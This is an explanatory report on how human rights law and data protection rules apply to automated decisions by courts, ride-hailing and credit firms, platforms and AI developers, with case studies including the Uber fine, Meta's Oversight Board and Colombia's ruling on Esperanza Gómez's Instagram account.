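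But delay can also deny people a fair hearing. Brazil had more than 80 million cases awaiting judgment, and its Supreme Court uses a program called VICTOR to help assess whether appeals are admissible. One task that took a person 44 minutes on average takes VICTOR a few seconds. Satterthwaite accepts that a country with such a backlog might reasonably take some risks, after consulting widely and considering simpler tools.

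Keeping a person in charge is also difficult. If a software-generated summary leaves out a piece of evidence, it can change a judge's decision even if she writes the whole judgment herself. Satterthwaite doubts that checking the software's work is always a solution, since a judge who repeats the work loses the time she was supposed to save, and a judge who doesn't repeat it has little to check the software against. The same problem arises whenever a company promises that an employee reviews its software's decisions.

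### A driver locked out of his account

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for letting software suspend drivers' accounts. CNIL, the French regulator that worked with it on the case, confirms the sum in *Automated decisions* (2026). A French human rights organisation had complained in 2020 on behalf of more than 170 drivers. The Dutch authority found that Uber's systems suspended drivers without any human involvement, temporarily for suspected fraud and temporarily or permanently for low passenger ratings. It also found, according to PPC Land (2026), that Uber had not told drivers enough about how these decisions worked.

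Uber has appealed. Sterling reports in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* that Uber said suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it had never automated permanent ones. Uber also called the fine disproportionate, saying that only 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts because of low ratings in 2021. That figure covers one of the five years in question and leaves out suspensions for fraud, so it is a poor measure of how many people the system affected.

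The fine rests on Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which restricts decisions made by software alone that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) explains that a company may still make such decisions if a contract requires them, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. When the company relies on a contract or on consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. A forerunner of the rule, a French law of 1978, barred courts from relying solely on automated processing for decisions that assessed someone's behaviour.

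Suppose a ride-hailing company's software permanently closes a driver's account because it flags his long detours as possible fare inflation. He took the detours because a bridge was closed. He needs the company to give him notice, reasons, a chance to respond, an impartial decision-maker, review and a remedy. Article 14 requires none of these from the company, so how much of each he gets depends on other law.

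A person whose account stops working also needs to know that software made the decision and what they are suspected of. The GDPR requires companies to disclose automated decisions of this kind and to provide "meaningful information about the logic involved". According to PPC Land, the Dutch authority's view is that a message saying the account is closed does not meet that requirement.

Reasons are more useful to him than a description of the model. If the company writes only that it has detected fraudulent activity, he can do little except deny it. If it lists eleven trips on which he drove at least a third further than the recommended route, he can look up the dates and mention the bridge. The EU's Court of Justice dealt with a similar problem in the 2025 Dun & Bradstreet case, in which a mobile phone company had refused a woman in Austria a contract after an automated credit check. The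 court held that the company responsible must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data. If a company claims a trade secret, it must take that claim to the competent authority or court, which decides what the person may see. Loomis had no such procedure, although he had much more at stake than a phone contract.

A chance to respond is most useful before the decision takes effect. The deputy chair of the Dutch authority said that a person should have looked at the Uber cases first. But if a passenger reports an assault, the company has good reason to suspend the driver at once and hear his side within a day or two. A suspicion about detours is less urgent, so the company could let him keep driving while it asks for his explanation. Article 22 gives people a right to contest a decision but does not specify when they must be heard, so a company may try to satisfy it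 with an appeal form that nobody reads for three weeks.

The employee who reads the form works for the company and cannot be impartial as Article 14 requires a tribunal to be. European law requires less. Data protection authorities have long said that human involvement must not be "a token review", and in a 2025 draft the Dutch authority added that the reviewer must have real authority to overrule the software and must use it when warranted. The employee also needs to see the driver's route and the road closures, which show that he is telling the truth, because a fraud score of 94 alone gives her no grounds to reinstate him.

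The Covenant helps the driver again when he seeks review by an independent body, because his contractual dispute is a suit at law and the state must provide a tribunal for it. A court can also order a remedy that covers his losses. If he usually earned €600 a week and was locked out for three weeks, reinstatement alone would leave him €1,800 short. A regulator's fine does not repay drivers either. Sterling reports that PersonalData.io, a Swiss digital rights group that helped the French drivers, is preparing a class action to seek compensation.

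A more specific law, the EU's directive on platform work, now covers much of this. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law. It requires a human to make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account. The company must give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect and answer a request for review within two weeks, deadlines that don't follow from the words "fair hearing" or "effective remedy".

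### Scores that one company makes and another uses

A company can try to avoid Article 22 by having another firm calculate the score and its own employee sign the decision. The EU's Court of Justice largely ruled this out in its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplies scores to lenders. The court held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The agency then has to meet the conditions of Article 22, even though the lender decides whether to grant the loan.

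In *Loomis*, the Wisconsin court asked whether the sentencing judge had other reasons for his decision, and was satisfied that he did. The European court instead looked at how heavily the user relied on the score, though the comparison has limits because the GDPR does not govern criminal sentencing. A bank that refused 98 of every 100 applicants with a low score would find it hard to deny that it drew strongly on the scores, whatever other reasons its employees recorded.

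The protection is not secure. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as a list of conditions under which companies may use automated decisions. Under the proposal, a company may rely on software alone even where a person could have made the decision. The United Kingdom has already replaced its version. Since February 2026 British organisations may generally make significant decisions by software alone if they provide safeguards, with stricter rules for sensitive data such as health. The UN human rights office, by contrast, recommends meaningful human oversight and a right to challenge decisions that AI has only assisted, according to CADE's *UN rights office calls for stronger human rights checks on AI systems*. That would cover the driver whose account a tired employee closed on the software's advice, whereas Article 22 covers him only if her involvement was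 a formality. The right to an explanation in the EU's AI Act also covers decisions that a person made with the help of software the Act classes as high-risk.

### Complaints about deleted posts

When a platform removes a user's post, she will often struggle to show that the removal affected her as significantly as losing a job or a loan. The EU's Digital Services Act gives her a procedure even if she can't. A platform that restricts a post or an account must send the user a statement of reasons. The statement must give the facts behind the decision, the law or term of service the platform relied on, whether software detected the content or made the decision, and how to challenge the decision.

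Except on small platforms, she then has at least six months to complain to the platform free of charge. Qualified staff must supervise complaint handling, and the platform may not decide complaints by automated means alone. If she loses, she can go, at little or no cost, to an outside dispute body that a national regulator has certified as independent and expert. The body's decisions do not bind the platform, but she can still go to court.

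The Act also lets people complain when a platform refuses to remove something they have reported. This partly answers Griffin's objection that a woman who encounters abuse the software has missed has no removal to appeal. She can challenge the platform's refusal to act on her report, but she still has to find and report every post herself.

This is closest to a remedy under Article 2(3) of the Covenant. The outside body somewhat resembles a tribunal, but it cannot give a binding judgment, so a state could not offer it in place of a court where Article 14 requires one. This limit hardly matters for most deleted posts. A user who wants a joke restored needs a quick answer from someone who was not involved in deleting it, and she would probably not sue even if she were certain of winning.

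### What a reversal rate can show

The share of appeals that succeed does not reliably show how often platforms go wrong, because users choose which removals to appeal, and those are unlikely to be typical. If reviewers restore half the posts that users complain about, it does not follow that the software is wrong half the time.

Suppose a platform removes 100,000 posts, of which 10,000 were lawful and within its rules. Users appeal 5% of the wrongful removals (500) and 0.5% of the correct ones (450). Reviewers reverse 90% of the first group (450) and, by mistake, 4% of the second (18). They therefore reverse 468 of the 950 removals they review, or 49%, although only 10% of all removals were wrong.

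Now suppose that the people who broke the rules become just as willing to appeal, perhaps because the platform has added a large button. They file 4,500 appeals. The reviewers, no better or worse than before, restore 450 + 180, or 630, of 5,000 posts, and the reversal rate falls to about 13%. The software has not improved at all. In general,

reversal rate = (e × a × r + (1 − e) × b × s) / (e × a + (1 − e) × b)

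where e is the share of removals that were wrong, a and b are the rates at which people appeal wrong and correct removals, and r and s are the shares of those appeals that succeed. A platform that publishes only the reversal rate leaves outsiders with one equation and five unknowns.

A low reversal rate may also mean that the reviewers approve whatever the software did. In the example, if they restored only 10% of the wrongly removed posts and none of the others, the rate would be about 5%, and the platform could present this as proof of accuracy. Outside dispute bodies see an even less typical set of cases, from people who have already lost once and have the patience to try again. If such a body finds for the user whenever a platform fails to send it the post, some of its reversals will result from that failure and not from a review of the post.

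Many people are missing from appeal figures because they do not know they can object. PPC Land reports that in a survey by the Dutch authority, nearly two in five people were unaware of their right to have a person step in when software decides something about them. To estimate the software's error rate, a platform would need independent reviewers to judge a random sample of removals, including those nobody appealed, without seeing the software's decisions. It would also need to mix in some posts the software had left up, or the reviewers would guess that every post had been removed. Reversal rates are still useful for comparing similar cases over time, and a sudden rise in successful appeals about one rule is a good reason to examine that rule.

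### Whether people feel fairly treated

Some researchers measure procedural fairness by asking people how fair a process seems. In 2023 Mireia Yurrita and colleagues published an experiment in which 267 people judged automated decisions on loan applications. The researchers varied whether the applicant received an explanation, whether a human oversaw the process and whether the applicant could contest the result. Explanations raised people's ratings of how fair the information was, and the chance to contest raised their ratings of how fair the procedure was, but human oversight had no detectable effect.

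The last result is awkward for European law, which relies heavily on human involvement, but it does not show that oversight is useless. The participants reacted to a description of a process, which could not show them whether the overseer catches mistakes. An overseer matters to the driver with the closed bridge mainly because she may get his account back, whether or not he thinks better of the company for employing her.

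People's judgments of fairness also depend on whether they win. In a 2020 experiment, Ruotong Wang, Maxwell Harper and Haiyi Zhu found that participants rated an algorithm as fairer when it decided in their favour, and that this outweighed the effect of telling them that the algorithm was heavily biased against particular groups. Under Article 26, a system that favours most people and discriminates against a few is still discriminatory, even if the majority rate it as fair. A company could also raise its ratings with a friendly explanation that leaves out the real reason for a refusal. The applicant would feel better treated but be less able to contest the decision.

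The law gives some weight to appearances. Pakistan's Supreme Court, in a 2025 judgment on judges' use of AI that Satterthwaite quotes, held that "justice must be seen as legitimate by those it serves". The UN Human Rights Committee requires a tribunal to look impartial as well as be impartial. But its test is how the tribunal would appear to a reasonable observer who knows the relevant facts and has no stake in the result. A survey of winners and losers does not measure that. Surveys are better suited to questions about notice and reasons. If a company sends its drivers an explanation and most of them cannot say afterwards what the company accused them of, the explanation has not served its legal purpose.

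## What international law asks of private companies

The Dutch authority could fine Uber because the GDPR applies to companies. But according to the UN Human Rights Committee's *General Comment No. 31* (2004), the Covenant's obligations bind states and have no "direct horizontal effect", so they do not by themselves apply between private parties. If a company rejects a job applicant because of her sex, she cannot sue it under Article 26 unless her own country's law lets her.

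The Committee holds that states must also protect people from acts by private parties, including companies, that would impair their Covenant rights, so far as those rights can apply between private parties. A state may violate the Covenant by permitting such acts or by failing to take reasonable care to prevent, investigate, punish or redress them. The Committee does not list every right this covers, but it clearly states that Article 26 requires states to protect people from discrimination in work and housing. The duty therefore covers discrimination by a hiring tool more clearly than a company's deletion of a post.

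### A hiring tool, from the vendor to the state

Suppose a vendor trains a CV-screening model on ten years of an industry's hiring decisions. The model learns to give lower scores to applicants with gaps in employment, which are more common among the women in the data. An employer licenses the model and invites 300 of 1,000 qualified men to interview, but only 150 of 1,000 equally qualified women.

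The vendor has no duties to the rejected women under the Covenant and no contract with them. Its contract with the employer may entitle the employer to a tool that works as described. National law can add duties. In the Workday case, for example, the applicants could sue the vendor on the theory that it acted as an agent of the employers who used its software.

The employer made the decision, so in most countries it is the obvious party to sue under equality law. But it has no direct obligations to the women under the Covenant either, unless it is a public body. A city council that used the same tool would be part of the state, which is responsible for public authorities "at whatever level", so the council's rejections could themselves violate Article 26.

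If the employer is private, the state has a duty to protect the women from discrimination. It does not breach the Covenant every time an employer discriminates, just as it does not violate the right to life every time someone commits murder. A tribunal would consider whether the state's law covers unintentional discrimination, whether a regulator investigates complaints, and whether a rejected applicant can obtain the selection rates and receive compensation through the courts. The Committee adds that failing to investigate an alleged violation may be a separate breach, and that economic considerations do not excuse a state from giving effect to the Covenant. A government therefore could not defend exempting AI start-ups from equality law on the ground that it wanted to attract investment.

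A woman who got no remedy in the national courts could complain to the Committee if her state accepts complaints. The Committee could find that the state had failed to protect her rights and call for compensation and a change in the law, but it could not order the vendor to fix the model. If the vendor is abroad, its home state probably owes her little, because a state has duties to people in its territory or subject to its jurisdiction. Her own state can still regulate the employer that uses the tool.

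### The Guiding Principles

The United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* address companies as well as states. John Ruggie, a political scientist appointed by the UN, drafted them. The UN Human Rights Council endorsed them in 2011, but they are not a treaty. Their three parts cover the state's duty to protect people from abuse by companies, the company's responsibility to respect human rights, and victims' access to remedy.

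The duty to protect mostly restates what states already owe, including enforcement of their existing laws. According to the official commentary, which the non-profit Shift publishes online, failure to enforce such laws, including those on discrimination and labour, is often a significant gap. A country may therefore need inspectors to review complaints about hiring software more than it needs a new statute on the subject.

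The responsibility to respect human rights applies even where national law does not address the issue. It covers, at a minimum, the rights in the Covenant, the Universal Declaration and the treaty on economic and social rights, along with the main labour standards. A company should publish a policy, carry out human rights due diligence, and help repair harm it causes or contributes to. Under the third part, access to remedy, states should provide courts and other procedures, and companies should have their own complaints procedures.

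Due diligence has four steps: assess the effects on people, act on the findings, track whether the action worked, and report on it. The vendor in the example could run pairs of CVs through its model that differ only in a two-year gap, and ask women's organisations and trade unions what else to test. If the gap lowered the score, the vendor could remove that feature and test again. After the sale it would need interview rates from its customers, since a model that passes in testing may fail on real applicants. Ordinary corporate risk management looks similar, but it measures the risk to the company. A lawsuit might cost the vendor very little even if thousands of women lost interviews, but under the Guiding Principles the vendor should set its priorities by the harm to the women.

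What a company should do about harm also depends on its part in it. The Guiding Principles distinguish between causing harm, contributing to it, and being directly linked to it through a business relationship. Take a developer of a large language model:

- If the developer uses its own model to screen its own applicants, and the model marks down women, the developer causes the harm. It should stop and provide a remedy.
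- If it sells a screening product that it knows, or should know, has this defect, it contributes to the harm its customers do. It should fix the product, press its customers to stop using the old version, and share in the remedy.
- If a customer builds a screening tool on the developer's general-purpose model, against the developer's terms and without its knowledge, the developer is probably only linked to the harm. It should use whatever influence it has over the customer, and consider ending the relationship if that fails. The Guiding Principles do not expect it to pay for a remedy.

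A developer therefore has a financial reason to say that it is only linked to a harm, not contributing to it. In advice about banks, the UN human rights office said that a lender that is initially only linked to a harm may eventually be contributing to it if it knows the harm is continuing and takes no reasonable steps in response. The same should hold for a developer that receives a credible report of harm involving a customer and keeps serving that customer. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can cut the customer off. Releasing the model's weights for anyone to download removes that option, so most of the developer's influence then comes before release.

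In September 2025, Microsoft disabled some cloud and AI services for a unit of the Israeli defence ministry after the Guardian reported that the military was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers. The company based its decision on its terms of service, which prohibit mass surveillance of civilians. Due diligence is meant to find such problems, but Microsoft acted after journalists had found this one.

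No court hears complaints that a company has ignored the Guiding Principles. The nearest equivalent is a network of government offices called National Contact Points, which mediate complaints under similar guidelines from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. These offices cannot compel a company to take part.

### A treaty in draft and a directive cut back

Governments have been negotiating a binding treaty on business and human rights since June 2014, when the Human Rights Council set up a working group proposed by Ecuador and South Africa. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *UN binding treaty* lists five drafts, published between 2018 and 2023. More than 35 states took part in consultations in May 2026, according to ESCR-Net's *UN treaty on business and human rights*, and the working group met for its twelfth session in October. It had no new draft to discuss.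 PBI Canada (2025) reported that the chair had ruled one out before the session and that a revised text was planned for 2027. CIDSE (2026), an alliance of Catholic development organisations, wants negotiators to prioritise the treaty's substance over speed and considers the EU's engagement crucial.

The drafts of the treaty require states to regulate companies and make them liable in national law, so the woman rejected by the hiring tool would still depend on her state, as she does under the Covenant. However, her state's duties would be much more exact than "reasonable care", so she could more easily show that it had ignored them.

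The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/1760 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) made human rights due diligence a legal duty for large companies, but the EU scaled it back in February 2026, before any company had to comply. The directive originally covered EU companies with more than 1,000 employees and €450 million in turnover. As amended, it covers those with more than 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion in turnover. Foreign companies are covered if their turnover within the EU exceeds €1.5 billion, regardless of how many people they employ. Member states must write the rules into national law by July 2028, and companies must comply from July 2029. The European Parliament's *Certain corporate sustainability reporting and due diligence requirements (Omnibus I)* (2026) puts the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide turnover.

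The cuts also removed the article that required every member state to let victims sue for damages, so whether a company is liable may now depend on the country. Rühl (2026), in *The King is Dead, Long Live the King*, urges states to provide for such claims anyway. The European Commission explains that where national law makes a company liable, victims are entitled to full compensation.

The directive is poorly suited to AI. Laws of this type grew out of concern about suppliers, such as mines that use forced labour. *Human Rights in the AI Supply Chain* (Johnston, 2025) assesses how well they cover the suppliers of AI companies. The directive covers a company's customers and distributors only when they distribute, transport or store its product on its behalf, and an employer that uses a model to screen applicants does none of these. During the negotiations, campaigners asked for broader coverage.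 The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *CSDDD downstream impacts of technology* argues that companies should examine how customers use their technology, including generative AI.

The directive may also apply to how an AI system is designed. The consultancy BSR argues that design is part of a company's own operations, which the directive covers in full. That seems right for a vendor that built the defect into its product, but the argument is less helpful when a customer puts a sound general-purpose model to a bad use.

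The directive also covers the three Covenant rights differently. Its annex lists unequal treatment in employment among the abuses companies must look for, but not unfair hearings or restrictions on free expression. Those count only under a residual clause for rights in the listed treaties, and only if a company can commit the abuse, could reasonably have foreseen it, and directly impairs an interest the treaty protects. A large employer would therefore have trouble arguing that the directive does not cover its hiring software, but a platform could more easily argue that it does not cover a deleted post.

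### What Meta has promised, and to whom

Meta has gone further than most companies in voluntarily adopting the Covenant. In its human rights policy, published in March 2021, Meta commits to the Guiding Principles and lists the Covenant among the texts it will respect. It also promises due diligence, yearly public reports and access to remedy. The Oversight Board applies the three-part test under this commitment, using Meta's published rules in place of the law.

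The substitution can produce results that Meta did not choose. In January 2021 the company suspended Donald Trump from Facebook indefinitely after the attack on the US Capitol. The Oversight Board agreed that the danger justified a suspension, but Meta's rules did not provide for an indefinite one, and the Board would not let the company invent a penalty. It gave Meta six months to choose a penalty consistent with its rules, and Meta chose a two-year suspension. The legality requirement constrained Meta in this case, though scholars such as Douek doubt that human rights law often constrains companies in this way.

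Under the Oversight Board's charter, Meta must carry out the Board's decision about a particular post or account unless doing so would break the law. The Board can order Meta to restore a post or to remove one, as it did in *AI Video Faking UK Politician’s Immigration Views*, which concerned a deepfake containing hate speech against refugees. Meta must respond publicly to the Board's policy recommendations but may decline them. In 2023 the Board ordered Meta to remove a video in which Hun Sen, then Cambodia's prime minister, threatened his opponents with violence, and recommended suspending his accounts for six months. Meta removed the video but did not suspend the accounts. The Board cannot award damages, and it depends on money that Meta pays into a trust.

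By the Board's count, Meta had carried out or begun about three-quarters of the Board's more than 300 recommendations by late 2025. Some of these changed how the software works. After the breast cancer case, Instagram improved its detection of text in images. In one 30-day period in 2023, this sent human reviewers about 2,500 posts that the software would previously have removed. That is a real gain for the people who posted them, though the number is tiny compared with total removals. The political cartoon case is less encouraging. Of the 215 users who appealed against the cartoon's removal, 98% won, but Meta had not connected the appeals to the image bank.

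In 2026 the Board has turned to cases about disabled accounts, where a user loses everything they have posted if the ban is a mistake. In June it found that one ban raised "due process concerns", according to MediaPost's *Meta Oversight Board Challenges Account-Banning Process* (2026). The Oversight Board's *Meta's Approach To Disabling Accounts To Be Examined in Authoritarian Profile Case* (2026) announced another case on 2 December, about an Instagram account with Romanian fascist leaders in its profile picture and a racial slur in its name.

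Meta's moderation errors have continued. On 20 October the Oversight Board (2026) published a statement by its co-chairs about Meta's handling of elections. Meta had wrongly acted against the Instagram account of "No Kings", an American protest movement, and had restricted advertising accounts linked to President Lula under its fraud rules during Brazil's election campaign. IANS's *Oversight Board criticises Meta over election-related moderation errors* (2026) reports that the Board thought Meta's safeguards should have caught the first mistake and that specialist reviewers should have seen the second case. The Board also asked why the accounts were not in Cross-Check, a programme that gives prominent users extra human review. *Oversight board blasts Meta for removing content linked to 'No Kings' movement* (Combs, 2026) reports that Meta blamed technical glitches. The co-chairs' statement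 is not binding on Meta, and the Board was still asking for checks on automated enforcement five years after its breast cancer decision.

### Arabic and Hebrew

The most thorough test of Meta's commitment is probably an assessment that BSR published in September 2022. The Board had recommended an independent review of whether Meta moderated Arabic and Hebrew content without bias, and Meta hired BSR to examine its conduct during the fighting in Israel and Gaza in May 2021.

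BSR concluded that Meta's actions appeared to have harmed Palestinian users' freedom of expression and assembly, political participation and freedom from discrimination. Meta had removed too much lawful Arabic content and too little Hebrew content that broke its rules. It had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but not in Hebrew. It sent Arabic posts to reviewers without regard to dialect, so a reviewer might not have understood a Palestinian's post well. A contractor working from a US government list of terrorist organisations, which included the Al-Aqsa Martyrs' Brigades, also added #AlAqsa to a list of blocked hashtags. Al-Aqsa is also the name of one of the holiest mosques in Islam, and people searching for news of events there could not find posts under the hashtag.

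BSR found no intentional bias, but several instances of unintentional bias. Lack of intent would not have been a defence for a state under Article 26, and a state would have struggled to justify having a classifier in only one of the two languages. BSR did not publish error rates, so outsiders cannot tell how much they differed between the two languages.

Meta accepted ten of the 21 recommendations in full and four in part, promised to study six and rejected one. A year later it reported that it had a working Hebrew classifier and was routing more Arabic posts by dialect. In October 2023, after the Hamas attack of 7 October and the start of the war in Gaza, The Wall Street Journal reported that Meta was not using the Hebrew classifier on Instagram comments because it had too little data. Meanwhile, Meta had lowered the confidence its software needed before hiding comments from the Palestinian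 territories as hostile, from 80% to 25%. Because the software was known to make more mistakes in Arabic, this change was bound to harm mainly the people BSR had identified, although there can be good reasons to lower a threshold in an emergency.

That December the Board decided two cases from the war, about a video from Gaza's al-Shifa hospital and a video of an Israeli woman begging her kidnappers not to kill her. Meta's software had removed both while the company was using lower thresholds for removing content. Meta restored the videos behind warning screens before the Board overturned the removals.

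### Whether AI developers have followed

Microsoft and Google committed to the Guiding Principles before they sold large language models, and those commitments cover their AI products. Newer companies have made less formal commitments. Since 2025, OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, has called human rights "paramount" to the company's mission and ruled out uses such as persecution and mass surveillance. Anthropic trained its early Claude models on principles drawn partly from the Universal Declaration. Such principles shape what a model writes, but they do not commit the company to investigating harm and compensating the people affected.

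OpenAI's usage policies prohibit customers from automating high-stakes decisions about employment, housing or credit without human review, and Anthropic's require a qualified person to review similar uses. These terms give developers influence over their customers, which they should use under the Guiding Principles. But rejected applicants cannot enforce the terms and will seldom know which model processed their CVs.

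Some developers have also taken the first step of due diligence on discrimination. In 2023 Alex Tamkin and colleagues at Anthropic asked Claude 2 to make 70 kinds of decisions about imaginary people, including loan and job decisions, and varied only the person's age, sex and race. Without correction, the model tended to favour women and non-white people and to disfavour people over 60. Instructions not to discriminate reduced these differences considerably. But the study tested only one model, and a customer that connects a newer model to its own applicant database has to repeat the test.

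At least up to the end of 2025, the AI developers had nothing like the Oversight Board. If a chatbot company closes a user's account or its model refuses to discuss a protest, the user can complain only to the company. The Board has clear weaknesses, but it has forced Meta to explain thresholds, image banks and blocked hashtags that the public would not otherwise have known about.

### How a promise ends

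In January 2025 Meta loosened its rules on hateful conduct, ended its fact-checking programme in the United States and announced that it would use automated removal mainly for severe violations. Meta had promised due diligence in its human rights policy, but the Oversight Board complained in April that it had made the changes hastily and had not said what due diligence, if any, it had done. The Board could ask Meta to assess the effects afterwards but could not suspend the changes in the meantime.

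Meta reported that its enforcement mistakes in the United States fell by about half between the end of 2024 and the start of 2025, while bullying and violent content became slightly more common. Someone who cares mainly about wrongful removals might welcome that trade-off. But whether or not the policy was right, the people who would see more abuse had no right to be consulted, and no institution could make Meta wait.

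Google revised its commitments a month later. Since 2018, its AI principles had listed technologies it would not pursue, including weapons and any technology whose purpose contravened widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. In 2025 Google dropped the list, a change that no outside body had to approve. Under the new version, human oversight and due diligence should align with those same principles of law and human rights.

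National law can make it harder for a company to break a promise it has not withdrawn. In 2002 the Supreme Court of California let an activist, Marc Kasky, sue Nike over allegedly false statements about working conditions in its suppliers' factories. The court held that the statements were commercial speech and therefore subject to false advertising law. Nike settled the following year. An AI developer that advertised human rights testing it had never done could face a similar claim. However, the easiest way for a company to avoid this risk is to promise less, or not to mention the Covenant at all. The duties in the EU's directive do not depend on what a company has said about itself, but the directive will not apply to any company until 2029.

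## Courts that have applied the three rights to platforms

The Covenant does not directly bind private parties, but a country's own law can apply the same rights between them. In the fullest example, *Sentencia T-256 de 2025*, Colombia's Constitutional Court held that Meta had violated a woman's rights to free expression, equality and due process by closing her Instagram account. The ruling was the court's first broad treatment of content moderation.

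Esperanza Gómez Silva is a Colombian model also widely known for her work in pornography, mostly between 2009 and 2011. She opened her Instagram account in 2014 to earn money in other ways, and firms such as Netflix approached her to advertise their products. Between March and May 2021, Instagram removed at least 17 of her posts, mostly photographs, for offering sexual services. On 16 May it closed the account, which had more than five million followers. Meta counted at least 31 violations of its rules on nudity and sexual services. Gómez said she had posted only the kind of underwear photographs that other influencers post.

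### How a constitutional complaint reaches a company

In Colombia anyone can ask a judge for immediate protection of a fundamental right through an action called a tutela. A 1991 decree allows a tutela against a private party if the claimant is subordinate to it, as an employee may be to an employer, or defenceless against it. The court found that Gómez was both, because Meta had written a contract she could not negotiate, it alone interpreted and enforced the rules, and it had the technical power to delete everything she had posted. Almost anyone who uses a large platform is in the same position. The court dismissed Meta's Colombian subsidiary from the case because the subsidiary had no control over moderation.

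Meta argued that the case was a contract dispute for the civil courts. The court replied that a civil claim might compensate Gómez but would be slow and could not restore her fundamental rights. Meta also argued that she lived in Miami, because she had spent only 352 days in Colombia between January 2019 and December 2022. But she owned two homes in Colombia, had a company in Cali and advertised for Colombian firms. The court held that Colombian judges can hear an online dispute that clearly has effects in Colombia, even if it also has effects elsewhere.

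Applying due process to platforms required a further step, because the wording of the constitutional guarantee covers judicial and administrative proceedings but not companies. The court had already extended the guarantee to private bodies that punish people, including employers and schools. It reasoned that moderation is also punishment, since a platform can hide or delete a user's posts or close the account. Colombian law therefore gives users a procedural right against platforms that Article 14 does not.

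The Corte Constitucional took its three-part test from its own case law and that of the Inter-American Court of Human Rights, which applies a regional treaty. It also used a 2021 report by the UN Special Rapporteur on free expression about how moderation affects women, a 2024 report by her counterpart at the Organization of American States, and guidelines from UNESCO. It cited decisions of Meta's Oversight Board, including the one on breast cancer, to show how nudity rules can silence legitimate speech. Few of these texts could bind Meta, but Colombia's constitution could. It requires judges to interpret constitutional rights in line with the human rights treaties Colombia has ratified, including the Covenant.

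### Legality, aim and necessity

Under Colombian and Inter-American case law, only a law passed by the legislature can restrict speech. Applied literally, this requirement would make almost all moderation unlawful, because platforms such as Instagram write their own rules. The court therefore accepted a platform's rules in place of a law if they are precise, published in advance and easy to find. It added that judges should be especially careful when reviewing how a platform applies its rules, because elected representatives did not write them.

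Meta's rules did not fully meet this standard. They existed before the removals, but the details were scattered across sites outside Instagram's main terms, and some were available only in English. The notices Gómez received named a general policy but not the provision she had supposedly broken. One provision banned posts that indirectly offered sex, and treated suggestive emojis, sexualised regional slang and poses as signs of such an offer. The court considered this vague and warned that it could deepen the stigma against women and sexual minorities.

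The court readily accepted that Meta's rules had two legitimate aims. The first was to prevent trafficking, coercion and the sharing of sexual images of children or of people who had not consented. The second was to attract users whom sexual content might put off, which the court accepted because the constitution protects freedom of enterprise. On this point the Colombian test was less strict for Meta than Article 19 would be for a state, because Article 19 lists no commercial aim.

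The court ruled against Meta on the question of necessity. Gómez had quoted "Noche de Sexo", a song by the reggaeton duo Wisin & Yandel, in one caption, and Meta called this sexually explicit language. In others she wrote that people who knew her knew where to find her, which Meta interpreted as an implied offer of sexual services. The court pointed out that many Latin Americans quote reggaeton lyrics in everyday life. None of the pictures it reviewed showed genitals or sexual activity, and it could not see how removing them helped to prevent exploitation. Closing the account was also the harshest measure available. Meta could have limited who saw the posts or put warnings on them.

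The weak point in this reasoning is that the court never saw the 31 posts. Meta said it could not supply copies because it had permanently deleted the account. The court said the photographs it examined dated from after the closure. It concluded that no post had justified the closure because Gómez's version was plausible and Meta, which had controlled the evidence, produced none to contradict it. This approach to the burden of proof is sensible, since otherwise a platform could defeat any claim by deleting the account. But it establishes only that Meta failed to justify its decision, and some of the 31 removals may have been correct under Meta's rules.

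Meta produced two screenshots from its moderation team. One showed a request, dated 14 December 2021, to review 20 of the removals. The other showed a team member saying, in a discussion of her posts, that the content labelled as prostitution had not broken the rules but that the rest had.

### Equal treatment and a fair procedure

To support her equality claim, Gómez asked the Corte Constitucional to compare her account with those of four other women. All four had posted photographs of themselves in underwear or swimwear, two of them more explicit than hers, and their accounts were still open. Meta answered that it applied its rules to everyone and had acted on 104.3 million items for nudity or sexual activity since 2019, but it did not discuss the four accounts. The court applied its strictest equality test and found that Meta had not justified the difference in treatment. It suspected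 that Gómez's reputation outside Instagram had played a part.

Gómez chose the four accounts herself, so they are weak evidence of a pattern. Instagram had not closed them, but the court did not know how many of their posts it had removed. All four belonged to women, so the comparison cannot show that Meta treated Gómez worse because of her sex. It suggests that the reason was her past work in pornography, which the Covenant would protect only as an "other status". Still, a tribunal applying Article 26 could reasonably have asked Meta what objective criterion distinguished her photographs from theirs, which Meta did not explain.

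The findings on process have a firmer basis, because they concern what Meta told Gómez rather than what she had posted. Instagram counted violations as "strikes" but did not state in its notices whether a removal counted as one or how many she had left. Meta had published a scale of penalties for Facebook, but users could not tell whether Instagram used the same one. When Gómez appealed in June 2021, Instagram asked her to prove her identity with a photograph of herself holding a handwritten code. She took the photograph, but Meta could not show that it had given her a substantive reply.

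The court also could not find out whether a person or a program had made the decision. Meta described its system only in general terms, saying that its models find most violations before anyone reports them and that about 15,000 reviewers judge the harder cases. None of this showed what had happened to Gómez's posts. The court held that a platform should at least keep a record of who decides to close an account, under what conditions and why.

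The court accepted that platforms as large as Meta's cannot do without AI. But it worried that models learn the biases of the people who train them, and cited a Guardian investigation that found such tools tend to rate women in underwear or sportswear as more sexually suggestive than men dressed similarly. It considered human involvement essential for the most complex decisions, but did not say which those are. The judgment is therefore a limited precedent on automated decisions. The court did not find that a classifier had made a mistake, and it had no error rates or comparisons of rival models before it. It faulted Meta for being unable to explain how the decision was made, and a company could be just as unable to explain a decision made by a person.

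### What Gómez won

Gómez did not get her account back. Meta said that it could not restore a deleted account, and the court accepted this, though it called the company's explanation opaque. The court found that Meta had also violated her rights to work and to choose an occupation, and Meta did not dispute her former manager's estimate that she had lost about 298 million pesos a year. But the court refused to award damages, because a judge in a tutela can do so only when no other court can, and then only for direct losses, not lost profits. To recover the lost income, she would have to bring a separate civil claim.

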